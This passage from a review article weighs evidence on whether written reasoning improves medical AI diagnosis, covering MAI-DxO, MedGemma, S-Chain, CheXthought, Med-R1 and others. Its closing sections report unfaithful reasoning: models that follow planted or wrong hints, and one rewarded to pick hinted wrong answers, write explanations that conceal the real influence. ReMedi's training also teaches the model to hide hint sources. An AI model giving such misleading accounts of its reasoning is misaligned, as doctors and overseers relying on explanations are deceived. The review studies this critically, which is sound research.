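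In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks tests to distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

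For comparison, the team ran the same models with a short prompt and no panel. The models could still ask questions and order tests, so the comparison isolates the effect of the procedure.

| Method, using o3 | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
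| Several panels, with a final panel choosing the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, a single panel solved about ten more of the 304 cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining several panels gave a statistically significant gain, but part of it may come from running the model several times, which can improve accuracy without any staged procedure. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, and weaker models gained the most. o3 already reasons before it answers, which may be why an external procedure added little.

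The saving on tests was much clearer. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. The panel's early questions included whether the patient could have swallowed something in the hospital, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

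Unlike a clinician's correction or a better question from the panel, written steps about a finished note can't add new information about the patient. The panel's gains therefore don't transfer directly to a classifier that only has to label a complete record. The test cases also included no healthy patients, so the study could not measure false alarms.

A later version of the work, published in *Science* in October 2026, reached an accuracy of about 83%. In the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) writes that much of the improvement came from stronger base models and that the panel added to it. The best results used GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the Chinese report *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, 字母榜 (2026) describes a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own looked for nerve disorders, while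 the panel connected the symptoms with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

### Answers that never arrived

A model that reasons at length can reach its output limit before it gives an answer. Developers set this limit in tokens, which are words or word fragments. If the scoring software finds no answer within the limit, it counts the case as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point.

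*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested the smaller version of MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model answered 47.6% correctly with a direct prompt and 41.9% with a step-by-step prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, 750 answers changed from right to wrong and 512 changed from wrong to right.

Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the drop mainly to long deliberation that leads the model to abandon a correct answer. In one response about organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named atropine as the antidote, then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

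Their scoring may also have caused some of the errors. They limited each response to 256 tokens, or fewer than 200 words, and the software recorded the first valid answer letter in the response. One question describes a baby with curd-like white patches in the mouth, and the right answer is D, candidiasis. The step-by-step response begins with option A, tuberculosis, which it describes as rare in children. It reaches the limit partway through option B, and the software records the answer as A.

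The share of answers recorded as A rose from 45.9% with the direct prompt to 52.3% with the step-by-step prompt, although A was right for only 32.2% of questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the software failed to find an answer in only about 2% of step-by-step responses, but that figure would not include the candidiasis response, because the software did find a letter in it.

The result also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the team added three worked examples, step-by-step prompting scored 40.8% and direct prompting 35.7%, so the steps now helped. The most accurate method, at 51.8%, generated no text and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D as its next token. That favours direct prediction for this small model, but a fair comparison would let the step-by-step version finish.

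In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a newer and larger model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which they adapted to maternal and child health. They tested it on 217 pairs of related cases. The cases in each pair differ in details that change the diagnosis, and the model has to get both right. The table shows the results for the version with the most training.

| Method | Pairs with both diagnoses right |
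|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 53.5% |
| Reasoning on, limit of 3,000 tokens | 45.2% |
| Same output, also counting diagnoses stated in unfinished reasoning | 59.4% |
| Same output, with up to 512 more tokens to finish the answer | 63.6% |

Reasoning scored about ten points higher than direct answering on diagnosis when the team made the model finish its incomplete answers. It scored eight points lower in the first two rows because 94 of the 434 cases had no usable answer at the limit.

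In 75 of the 94 unfinished cases, the reasoning had already named a chosen diagnosis, and in 67 of those the model gave the same diagnosis when made to finish. The model often kept returning to a diagnosis it had already chosen. A higher token limit alone would probably not have solved the problem, since the last 1,000 tokens produced a usable answer in only eight more cases.

The extra text sometimes changed the answer. In one case it replaced juvenile arthritis with the correct diagnosis, bone cancer. In another it shortened "postpartum haemorrhage due to coagulopathy" to "postpartum haemorrhage" and lost credit. The study covers one family of models and one benchmark, and the two settings had different output limits. Even so, the results are a strong reason to check how many answers are missing before concluding that reasoning lowers accuracy.

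### Reasoning only when needed

Reasoning steps help on some questions and waste time on others, so a model could decide when to write them. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) told two small models to judge first whether a question needed reasoning, and to answer directly if it didn't. On four sets of medical questions, they compared this approach with always asking for steps.

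The selective method cut running time by 13% to 45%. In seven of the eight comparisons, accuracy fell by no more than 2.9 percentage points or rose slightly. In the other, it rose from 66.0% to 71.7%, but that test had only 244 questions, so the gain was 14 answers. The main comparison shows that these models could skip many explanations with little loss of accuracy. Because it had no condition in which the models always answered directly, it doesn't show whether the remaining explanations made the answers more accurate.

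Zhan and colleagues also asked one of the models for reasoning of a set length, from 100 to 600 words. Accuracy rose until the reasoning reached about 200 or 300 words, then declined. This is better evidence about the effect of length than the analysis by Wu and colleagues, because Zhan and colleagues chose the length, so difficult questions did not automatically receive longer reasoning. The best length for this seven-billion-parameter model may not suit a larger one that has learned to reason at length.

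### Length as a warning sign

Long reasoning could help identify errors, even if it doesn't cause them. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek R1, which answered 93 of 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam correctly. Its reasoning averaged 3,648 characters for right answers and 8,118 for wrong ones. They suggest treating answers with fewer than 5,000 characters of reasoning as more trustworthy.

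As a rough estimate, if the lengths in each group followed a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads, such a rule would flag about 30 of the 100 answers, and five of those would be wrong. One or two of the 70 or so unflagged answers would also be wrong. A doctor would have to review many correct answers to catch most of the errors, but the error rate among the unflagged answers would be about 2%, compared with 7% overall.

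That estimate is optimistic because the threshold comes from the same 100 questions, and seven errors are too few to locate it precisely. The lengths probably don't follow a bell curve either. A threshold for R1 wouldn't carry over to a model that typically writes more or less than R1, or to long hospital notes that need more discussion.

To use explanation length as a calibrated confidence score, a developer would need to measure how often answers are wrong at each length, then check those rates on new patients. Moëll and colleagues found a difference between two averages, which is a much weaker result. A model can also give a confident wrong answer after a short explanation, and its length would not help a reader detect the error.

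Repetition could be a more specific sign. Adewuyi and colleagues checked whether the model chose the same diagnosis more than once near the end of its reasoning. They found this in 35 of the 75 unfinished cases in which the model had named a diagnosis, but in only 15 of the 340 cases with a usable answer. Such repetition is good evidence that a model is stuck, but not necessarily that its diagnosis is wrong.

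Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest a test that doesn't use the reasoning text. They put each question's options in four orders and propose that the system decline to answer when its answers differ. The most common answer to each question appeared in an average of 70% of the orders. Using that answer raised accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%, but they don't report how accurate the model was at each level of agreement, which a hospital would need to know to set a cut-off. Sensitivity to order isn't limited to small medical models. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini lost 27 to 45 points on three sets of exam questions when the researchers reordered the options.

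A clinician can also sometimes catch errors by reading the reasoning. In one of R1's seven mistakes, about a newborn with bilious vomiting, the reasoning reached the right option but the final answer was different. A doctor who read both would have noticed the conflict. However, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* includes a case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, so a doctor who rejected every answer with a faulty explanation would also reject some correct ones.

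## Step-by-step reasoning in the classification of medical images

Unlike a model that reads clinical notes, a vision-language model has to describe an image in words before it can reason about it in writing. If it describes an enlarged heart as normal, its reasoning about the patient's breathlessness starts from a false premise, however long that reasoning is.

### Asking for steps

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on five collections of questions about medical images. Some questions ask for a diagnosis and others for something simpler, such as the type of scan. The direct prompt was "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The other asked the model to reason step by step and box its final answer. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the five collections.

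| Model | Type | Direct | With steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | General, open | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | General, open | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu 7B | Medical, open | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med 7B | Medical, open | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General, closed | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | General, closed | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
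| Grok 4 Fast | General, closed | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, and made almost no difference in the other. The two medical models lost the most accuracy. But Qwen3-VL scored higher with step-by-step reasoning on five non-medical datasets, including science diagrams and visual mathematics.

Results on ordinary classification tasks vary more. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) reports that most models became less accurate when they had to reason first, but Mistral 3.1 improved on three of five datasets: colon tissue, retinal photographs and endoscopy. Llama 3.2 improved only on colon tissue, and Gemma 3 only on endoscopy. In one case Mistral detected a polyp only when it reasoned first, but misidentified it as a tumour.

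### Whether the test favoured short answers

The two prompts in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* differ in more than reasoning, because only the direct prompt asks for a short answer. Reference answers in datasets of this kind are often only a word or two long. If the reference is "left lung" and the model's boxed answer is "a mass in the upper part of the left lung", strict scoring could count a reasonable answer as wrong.

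Hulu-Med's results fit this explanation. Its accuracy fell by 23 to 24 points on the SLAKE and Path-VQA collections, but by only 5 points on OmniMedVQA, where the model chooses from listed options and wording should matter less. The other models don't follow this pattern. All seven models lost some accuracy on OmniMedVQA, by an average of 5.8 points, close to the 6.0-point average across all five collections. Lingshu's 19-point drop made up nearly half of the models' combined loss on OmniMedVQA.

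The answer format therefore probably accounts for some of the measured harm in some models, but not all of it. A fairer test would also ask for step-by-step answers to end in a single word or phrase. Cut-off answers are a less likely cause here than in the MedGemma test, because these models could write up to 8,192 tokens.

### A misreading that turns into text

Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to how a model uses the image. When it answers directly, the model estimates p(answer | image, question). When it works in steps, it first generates a description from p(description | image, question), then generates its reasoning and answer from p(reasoning and answer | image, question, description). The image is still available in the second stage, but the team cites earlier research suggesting that a model's attention shifts from the image to its own text as the text gets longer.

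Suppose an X-ray has a faint line that might be the edge of a collapsed lung. A direct classifier can give that possibility some weight when it chooses a label. A model that has to describe the X-ray first may write "both lungs are fully expanded" and then choose a label as if that were certain. As in the break-even example with the knee findings, inaccurate findings can limit the accuracy of the label.

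To test this explanation, the team blurred the images in OmniMedVQA by increasing amounts. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 dropped sharply when they reasoned step by step, and more gradually when they answered directly. Replacing the image with a black one, or removing it, also hurt the step-by-step answers more than the direct ones.

This doesn't make direct answering more robust in a useful sense. A model that still scores well without an image must be drawing on the wording of the questions or on what is common in such collections. A model that reasons first might instead write that nothing is visible and be marked wrong, although that would be the better response in a hospital. The blur test is more informative because a blurred image still contains some of the evidence, but guessing from the question could also explain part of that gap.

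The team also tried to correct how the models read the images. On SLAKE, the only dataset with marked regions, they gave four models the coordinates of a box around the relevant area and a description of the image written by a more capable model. The table shows accuracy with neither aid and with both.

| Model | Direct, no aid | Steps, no aid | Direct, both aids | Steps, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
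| Qwen3-VL | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3 | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

With the aids, step-by-step reasoning no longer did worse than direct answering for three of the four models. The paper calls this a reversal, but step-by-step answers led by at most 0.2 points, or a handful of questions, so the steps added almost nothing even with good descriptions. The descriptions may also have contained some of the answers. If a description mentions fluid around the left lung, a model can answer a question about the disease from the text without interpreting the image.

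### Findings from experts and findings from the model

Harder cases provide stronger evidence that misreading is the main problem. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) presents a test built from 720 published radiology teaching cases, each with a short clinical history, about eight images and five possible diagnoses. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right diagnosis in 57.2% of cases.

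When four models received a radiologist's written summary of the images, their accuracy rose by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points, with GPT-5 rising from about 46% to about 88%. Accuracy fell by 3.0 to 12.5 points when the same models wrote their own descriptions or summaries before answering. The format of the intermediate stage was similar in both conditions, so most of the difference came from the quality of the findings.

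The radiologists' summaries probably make the task easier than a summary of a new patient would. They come from published cases with a known diagnosis, and someone who knows the diagnosis tends to emphasise the findings that support it. Yao and colleagues removed cases in which the clinical history revealed the diagnosis, but that doesn't remove hints from the summaries of the remaining cases.

Two medical experts also checked the models' reasoning in 50 cases. Of 202 steps, 44 contained errors, and 34 of those involved misreading an image. Logical errors were much less common.

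Built-in reasoning still helped on these cases, as it did for the Qwen3 models on clinical text. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 49.9% to 54.9% and GPT-5 mini's from 33.2% to 39.7%. But the smallest Qwen3.5 model could do substantially worse with reasoning, apparently because it kept repeating its first misreading. GPT-5 did worse with its own summaries, which is therefore evidence against making a model commit to a written description, but not against letting it reason.

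### Training a model to locate, describe, grade and classify

Developers can also train a model on correct examples of each step. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *S-Chain* with brain MRI scans of people with and without dementia. Three doctors selected slices from the scans and drew boxes around regions that Alzheimer's disease often affects. They then described visible changes, such as shrinkage of the hippocampus (a structure involved in memory), and graded them on standard scales. The final label is no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

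The model learns to write these outputs in order. With x for the image, b for the boxes, d for the description, g for the grades and y for the label, the probability of a complete answer is

p(b, d, g, y | x) = p(b | x) · p(d | x, b) · p(g | x, b, d) · p(y | x, b, d, g).

The image appears in every factor, so the label can depend on something in the scan that none of the earlier steps mentions.

The team trained five models twice, once on the labels alone and once on all four steps. The test set has 1,542 slices, and always choosing the most common label would be right for 36% of them.

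| Model | Type | Labels only | All four steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | Medical | 49.4% | 60.4% | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 46.8% | 55.7% | 8.9 |
| MedGemma | Medical | 45.9% | 59.4% | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | General | 50.5% | 55.0% | 4.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | General | 50.5% | 53.4% | 2.9 |

All five models improved, but the 1,542 test slices come from only nine patients. Slices of the same brain look alike, so a model that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify many others from that patient. An average patient accounts for 11% of the test set, so a change in how ExGra-Med classified one patient's slices could have produced its whole gain. Because all five models were tested on the same nine patients, their shared improvement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

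The training also differed in ways that favour the staged version. Qwen2.5-VL went through the data six times at five times the learning rate when it learned the steps, but only three times when it learned labels alone. For all five models, the staged version also learned from expert annotations that the label-only version never received, a problem shared by many comparisons of concept models. A better control would train a model on the same annotations but have it write the label first and the boxes, descriptions and grades afterwards, so that the label could not build on them.

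### Expert steps and machine-written steps

Le-Duc and colleagues also trained models on steps that GPT-4.1 had written after receiving the image and the correct label. The medical models were about 4 to 5 points more accurate when trained on the doctors' steps than on GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's steps were often plainly wrong. For one scan, it described a lesion pressing on the left frontal part of the brain, where the doctors had recorded no shrinkage and only a widened fissure.

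The boxes were even worse. After training on GPT-4.1's steps, ExGra-Med's boxes overlapped the doctors' boxes by an average of 4%, compared with 25% after training on the doctors' steps. (Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.) The doctors' steps had a smaller advantage over GPT-4.1's steps than over label-only training, so GPT-4.1's steps must also have beaten label-only training by several points. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the steps being correct.

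Further tests on ExGra-Med examined whether its descriptions used the marked regions.

| Version of ExGra-Med | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 49.4% |
| Trained on descriptions, grades and labels, without boxes | 44.4% |
| Trained on all four steps, with boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| Trained on all four steps, with correct boxes | 60.4% |
| Correct boxes also supplied at test, as coordinates | about 62% |
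| Correct boxes also supplied at test, drawn on the image | 73% |
| Correct boxes and descriptions supplied at test | 99% |

Supplying the correct box coordinates as four numbers barely helped, which suggests that the model made little use of them when it wrote its descriptions. Drawing the boxes on the image worked much better, and the descriptions then referred more consistently to the abnormalities inside them.

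The results with wrong or missing boxes are harder to explain. Boxes taken from other images kept about half of the gain over label-only training, while descriptions and grades without boxes did worse than labels alone. Wrong boxes beat no boxes by 11 points, which would be unexpected if accurate location were the main source of the benefit. With nine test patients, some of these differences may be due to chance.

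### Why supplying the descriptions gave 99%

Le-Duc and colleagues take the jump to 99% to mean that diagnosis is almost trivial once the description is right. If so, a description stage would be very attractive, because the only remaining difficulty would be reading the scan.

But the figure is suspiciously high for dementia. The original scans came with scores on the Clinical Dementia Rating, which clinicians base on interviews about memory and daily life. Brain shrinkage is related to these scores, but many people with visible shrinkage function well, and some people with dementia have fairly ordinary scans, so a description based only on what one slice shows should not predict the severity of dementia almost perfectly.

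A more likely explanation is that the descriptions gave away the label. Some patients in S-Chain have different labels on different slices, although a person's dementia doesn't vary between slices of the same scan. The labels may therefore partly reflect how each slice looks. If the doctors also used similar phrases for slices with the same label, the model only had to learn which phrases went with which label.

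Doctors who don't know the labels could write new descriptions of the same slices to test whether such descriptions contain the evidence for the diagnosis. Accuracy near 99% would show that they do. Until then, the 99% is an upper limit under unusually favourable conditions, and the 60.4% that ExGra-Med achieved with its own steps is the better guide to performance.

### Radiologists thinking aloud

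*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long et al., 2026) collected expert reasoning on a much larger scale, from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries who interpreted 50,312 chest X-rays. They explained their thinking aloud while dragging a cursor over the areas they were examining, and software linked each mark to the words spoken at that moment. A typical reading took 5.3 minutes and produced 117 words and 66 marks. The marks record deliberate pointing, so they are only a rough substitute for eye tracking.

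The readers could open the original radiology report after about two minutes, and at least three-quarters of the readings lasted longer than that. Some of the recorded reasoning may therefore justify a conclusion the reader had already seen.

The team trained four copies of the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the same X-rays but with different accompanying text for each copy. They tested the copies on 300 X-rays from each of two outside collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR. Half of the test X-rays were normal, so always answering "normal" would score 50%.

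| Training material | NIH | MIMIC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reasoning and cursor marks | 66.3% | 59.0% | 62.7% |
| Expert reasoning | 64.3% | 40.3% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary radiology reports | 57.7% | 43.3% | 50.5% |
| No further training | 51.0% | 29.7% | 40.3% |
| Reasoning written by GPT-5.2 | 28.3% | 21.7% | 25.0% |

Expert reasoning alone beat ordinary reports by only 1.8 points overall, well within the uncertainty of the test, with a gain of 6.6 points on the NIH images and a loss of 3.0 on the MIMIC images. Adding the cursor marks raised accuracy by another 10.4 points, nearly all of it from MIMIC. The marks mainly kept the model from reporting disease in healthy people. Accuracy on normal MIMIC X-rays rose from 35.3% to 68.7%, while accuracy on diseased ones rose only from 45.3% to 49.3%.

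None of the model's copies was trained on labels alone, so the experiment compares different kinds of training text and doesn't show whether reasoning works better than direct prediction. Every copy was also tested with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, which may have put the copy trained on ordinary reports at a disadvantage.

Training on GPT-5.2's reasoning made the model worse than it was before, which conflicts with S-Chain, where machine-written steps still improved accuracy. Radiologists who didn't know the source gave GPT-5.2's reasoning an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the human reasoning, so the quality of the writing doesn't explain the drop. Software extracted the findings from each answer by searching for set phrases, and unusual wording may have lowered this model's score, but the result still shows that reasoning readers rate highly can be poor training material.

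### What the cursor marks changed

Sharma and colleagues covered the diseased part of each X-ray with a black patch and checked whether the model still reported the disease. The copy trained on reasoning and marks still reported it in 4% of cases, the copy trained on reasoning alone in 6%, and the original model in 20%. Most of this improvement came without the marks, and the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance. The team did not test the copy trained on ordinary reports, which might have improved as well.

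When given no image, every model tested reported findings every time. Training on expert reasoning had made the models more responsive to the content of an X-ray, but had not enabled them to detect when the X-ray was missing.

It isn't clear how the marks improved accuracy. The average correlation between the model's heat maps and the radiologists' marks fell from 0.08 to about zero, which suggests that training did not make the model rely more on the image regions that radiologists marked. The marks may have acted as an extra training signal that improved the model in some other way, much as extra annotations can improve a direct classifier.

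The team also gave search paths based on radiologists' marks to models that had never trained on them. Among diseased X-rays on which Qwen3-VL had found nothing correct, a narrow search path led to a correct finding in 70%, compared with 12% for random points. For MedGemma 1.5, the figures were 76% and 41%. The random points are an important control because some failures would disappear in any second attempt. But the paths also added between 0.3 and 1.2 false findings per image on normal X-rays that the models had already read correctly.

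### Rewarding the answer with and without reasoning

Reinforcement learning allows a closer comparison, because a developer can reward correct answers while either requiring or forbidding written reasoning. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, both ways on multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA. Neither version received examples of good reasoning, so extra annotations can't explain a difference between them.

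During training, the model writes four responses to each question. In the reasoning version, a response earns one point for the right letter and one for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. In the direct version, a response with any text outside the answer earns zero. Training then makes responses that scored above the average of the four more likely, and the others less likely.

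This method rewards a whole response based on its final answer letter. If a model misdescribes a scan but still picks the right option, training makes the wrong description more likely along with the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes that the abnormality on an abdominal CT scan is "not immediately clear", then that a large dense mass could suggest urinary stones. It chooses the right answer, but stones don't normally look like a large mass.

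The team trained each version on one type of image at a time, such as CT or ultrasound, and tested it on all eight types. They repeated the experiment with five types of question. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test | With reasoning | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of image as in training | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Other types of image | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| All types of image | 69.9% | 72.5% |
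| All types of question | 74.6% | 75.2% |

Answering directly was more accurate than reasoning step by step in 42 of the 56 combinations in which the training and test images were of different types. Ultrasound was the main exception, where accuracy averaged 57.3% with reasoning and 54.4% without. Across question types, the overall difference was too small to matter much.

The results for diagnosis and grading are more mixed. When the models were trained and tested on diagnosis questions, both versions scored 98.3%. On grading lesions, the direct version led 96.3% to 86.2%. But when the models were trained on diagnosis and tested on grading lesions, the reasoning version led 73.9% to 63.8%.

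Lai, Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model without good medical examples reasons in ways it learned from general training, which can lead to errors on unfamiliar images. Their results are consistent with both this explanation and the one in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*. However, the training method mattered much more than whether the model reasoned. Ordinary training on the correct answers gave the same small model an average of only 54.1% across image types, well below either version.

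A later test of Med-R1 on a different set of CT questions found that reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy. *MedReason-R1* (2025) reports that Med-R1 scored 24.3% with reasoning and 24.6% without it. The paper's own model, also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 52.2% with reasoning and 51.7% without it. These tests turned reasoning on or off in a finished model, whereas the original experiment trained separate versions, so they don't replicate it. They do suggest that written reasoning contributes little to the accuracy of such models once training is over.

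Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, report an average accuracy of 81.2% for a model trained to locate, describe, diagnose and then check its own reasoning, compared with 78.4% for a fine-tuned Med-R1. They did not train a label-only version of their model, so the higher score does not settle whether intermediate reasoning makes classification more reliable.

### Comparing one scan with another

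Written reasoning may be more useful when a task requires comparing several images. In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen3.5 model to draw a box around a target in a series of scans, and another to write an explanation before drawing the box. A larger model that was shown the correct box wrote the training explanations, and a medical expert accepted 98% of a sample of 2,000.

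Explanations raised the average overlap between the predicted and correct boxes by 3.6 points, but the effect varied greatly by task. Overlap rose by about 15 points for finding what had changed between two scans and by 6.5 points for following a structure through a series. It fell by 2 to 3 points on three tasks that mainly involve matching something by its appearance. The explanations affected the predicted boxes, since replacing an explanation with one from a different task reduced the overlap by 12.2 points.

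This pattern makes sense if reasoning steps help mainly by adding computation. To find a new nodule, a model has to line up the anatomy in two scans, compare each region and ignore differences in the patient's position. Recognising the same patch of tissue in another image takes fewer steps, and describing its appearance in words can lose detail. Labelling a nodule as growing or stable also requires comparing two scans, so written reasoning is promising for that task, but Dukre and colleagues tested only the location of the box.

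## Tests of whether the written reasoning produced the answer

When Dukre and colleagues gave a model an explanation from a different task, its bounding boxes got worse, so the explanation must have influenced the output. Most studies of reasoning and accuracy include no such check. A model can score higher when it reasons even if the reasoning it writes down didn't determine its answer.

Researchers test faithfulness in three main ways. They plant a cue in the input and check whether it appears in the reasoning, compare the facts cited in the reasoning with the facts that affect the answer, or edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match.

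### Reasoning that contradicts the label

A simpler check is whether the reasoning and the label agree. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *ReMedi* on two systems that read hospital records and predict whether a patient will return within 15 days of discharge. KARE, an earlier system, learned to write reasoning and to predict the label as two parallel tasks. ReMedi, the paper's own system, learned to write both as one text. People checked whether the reasoning matched the label in 40 cases from each outcome, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the whole test set. The table shows how often the two agreed.

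| Outcome | KARE, human check | KARE, Gemini check | ReMedi, human check | ReMedi, Gemini check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readmission | 25% | 14% | 85% | 81% |
| Readmission | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

According to the paper's text, the mismatch occurred among the readmitted patients, which contradicts these figures. The figures are more plausible because language models without training on this task predicted readmission for nearly every patient when they reasoned first. We would therefore expect the mismatch to be reasoning that argues for readmission paired with a "no" label.

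KARE's labels were right for 78% of the patients who did not return. If its reasoning agreed with the label for only 25% of them, then for at least about half of these patients the label was right but the reasoning supported the opposite one, which would have misled a doctor who relied on it.

ReMedi's better agreement doesn't show that its reasoning determines its labels. For difficult cases, the developers gave the model the correct outcome, asked for reasoning that led to it, and discarded any reasoning that mentioned the hint. This trains a model to justify a known answer without revealing where the answer came from, which is the behaviour that cue tests are designed to detect.

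### Planting a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran a cue test that became the model for later ones. They filled the prompt with multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position.

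In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion and an answer placed in fake metadata. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The explanations that left the hint out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. In one example, the question asked what increases cancer risk, and the hint said the answer was fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

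In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues repeated the test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They compared results on the same questions with and without an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". The table shows what happened when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Chose the hinted option | Drop in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
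|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The models follow the hint partly because developers train them to use what users tell them, and a user who adds such a line appears to be supplying information. Their failure to mention the hint is harder to excuse. A wrong provisional diagnosis in a referral letter could sway the answer in the same way, and a doctor who read the explanation would see only clinical reasons. The team counted mentions by searching for set phrases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Mentioning the hint also did little to protect Claude from error, since it chose the wrong option about as often as the other models.

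The same team tried a version of Turpin's position cue, placing the right answer at B in three worked examples. When B was wrong, the models chose it for only 1% or 2% of the questions. No explanation mentioned the position, but this is little evidence of unfaithfulness because the position had almost no influence on the answers.

Moll and colleagues (2025) planted cues in questions about chest X-rays. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) lists the cues as a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box on the image. Moll and colleagues scored the models' explanations for clinical accuracy, for whether they acknowledged what had influenced the answer, and for whether their confidence was justified. Four board-certified radiologists helped validate the scoring. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the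 quality of its explanations.

A model's explanation can mention a text cue and omit an image cue, or the reverse. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this on non-medical images. They asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for the colour of a shape in 50 scenes, all of which it had answered correctly without cues. When marks on the image indicated a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong colour, the model chose it in 49 scenes. Its explanation mentioned the hint but not the marks in 35 of those, and mentioned neither in six.

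The model mentioned its cues far more often, which is the usual measure of openness, but it also made more errors. A hospital that compared models only on this measure could choose the one that is easier to mislead.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* changes the clinical content of a question instead of adding artificial hints. Across 11 models, the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases, and in 72.9% neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. These results are less serious than they sound, because the original answer was still defensible after the change in 98.5% of cases, so the models often had no reason to switch. The scoring also looked for the new term itself, so it would miss reasoning that took the change into account in other words.

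Two of the models did worse. Meditron-7B changed its answer without mentioning the new detail in 52.5% of cases, and a variant of DeepSeek R1 did so in 35.8%. In those cases, something missing from the written reasoning probably changed the answer.

### Comparing the facts a model names with the facts that matter

A planted cue can reveal only the influence that researchers chose to plant. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, instead estimated the influence of every fact in a medical question. GPT-4o listed the facts, such as the patient's vital signs, and wrote a version of the question without each one. The tested model then answered the original and each edited version 50 times. The effect of a fact m is

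effect(m) = D(P(answer | question without m) ‖ P(answer | full question)),

where P is the distribution of the model's answers and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For scale, a change from a 90–10 split between two answers to a 77–23 split gives about 0.07, and a change to 60–40 gives about 0.31.

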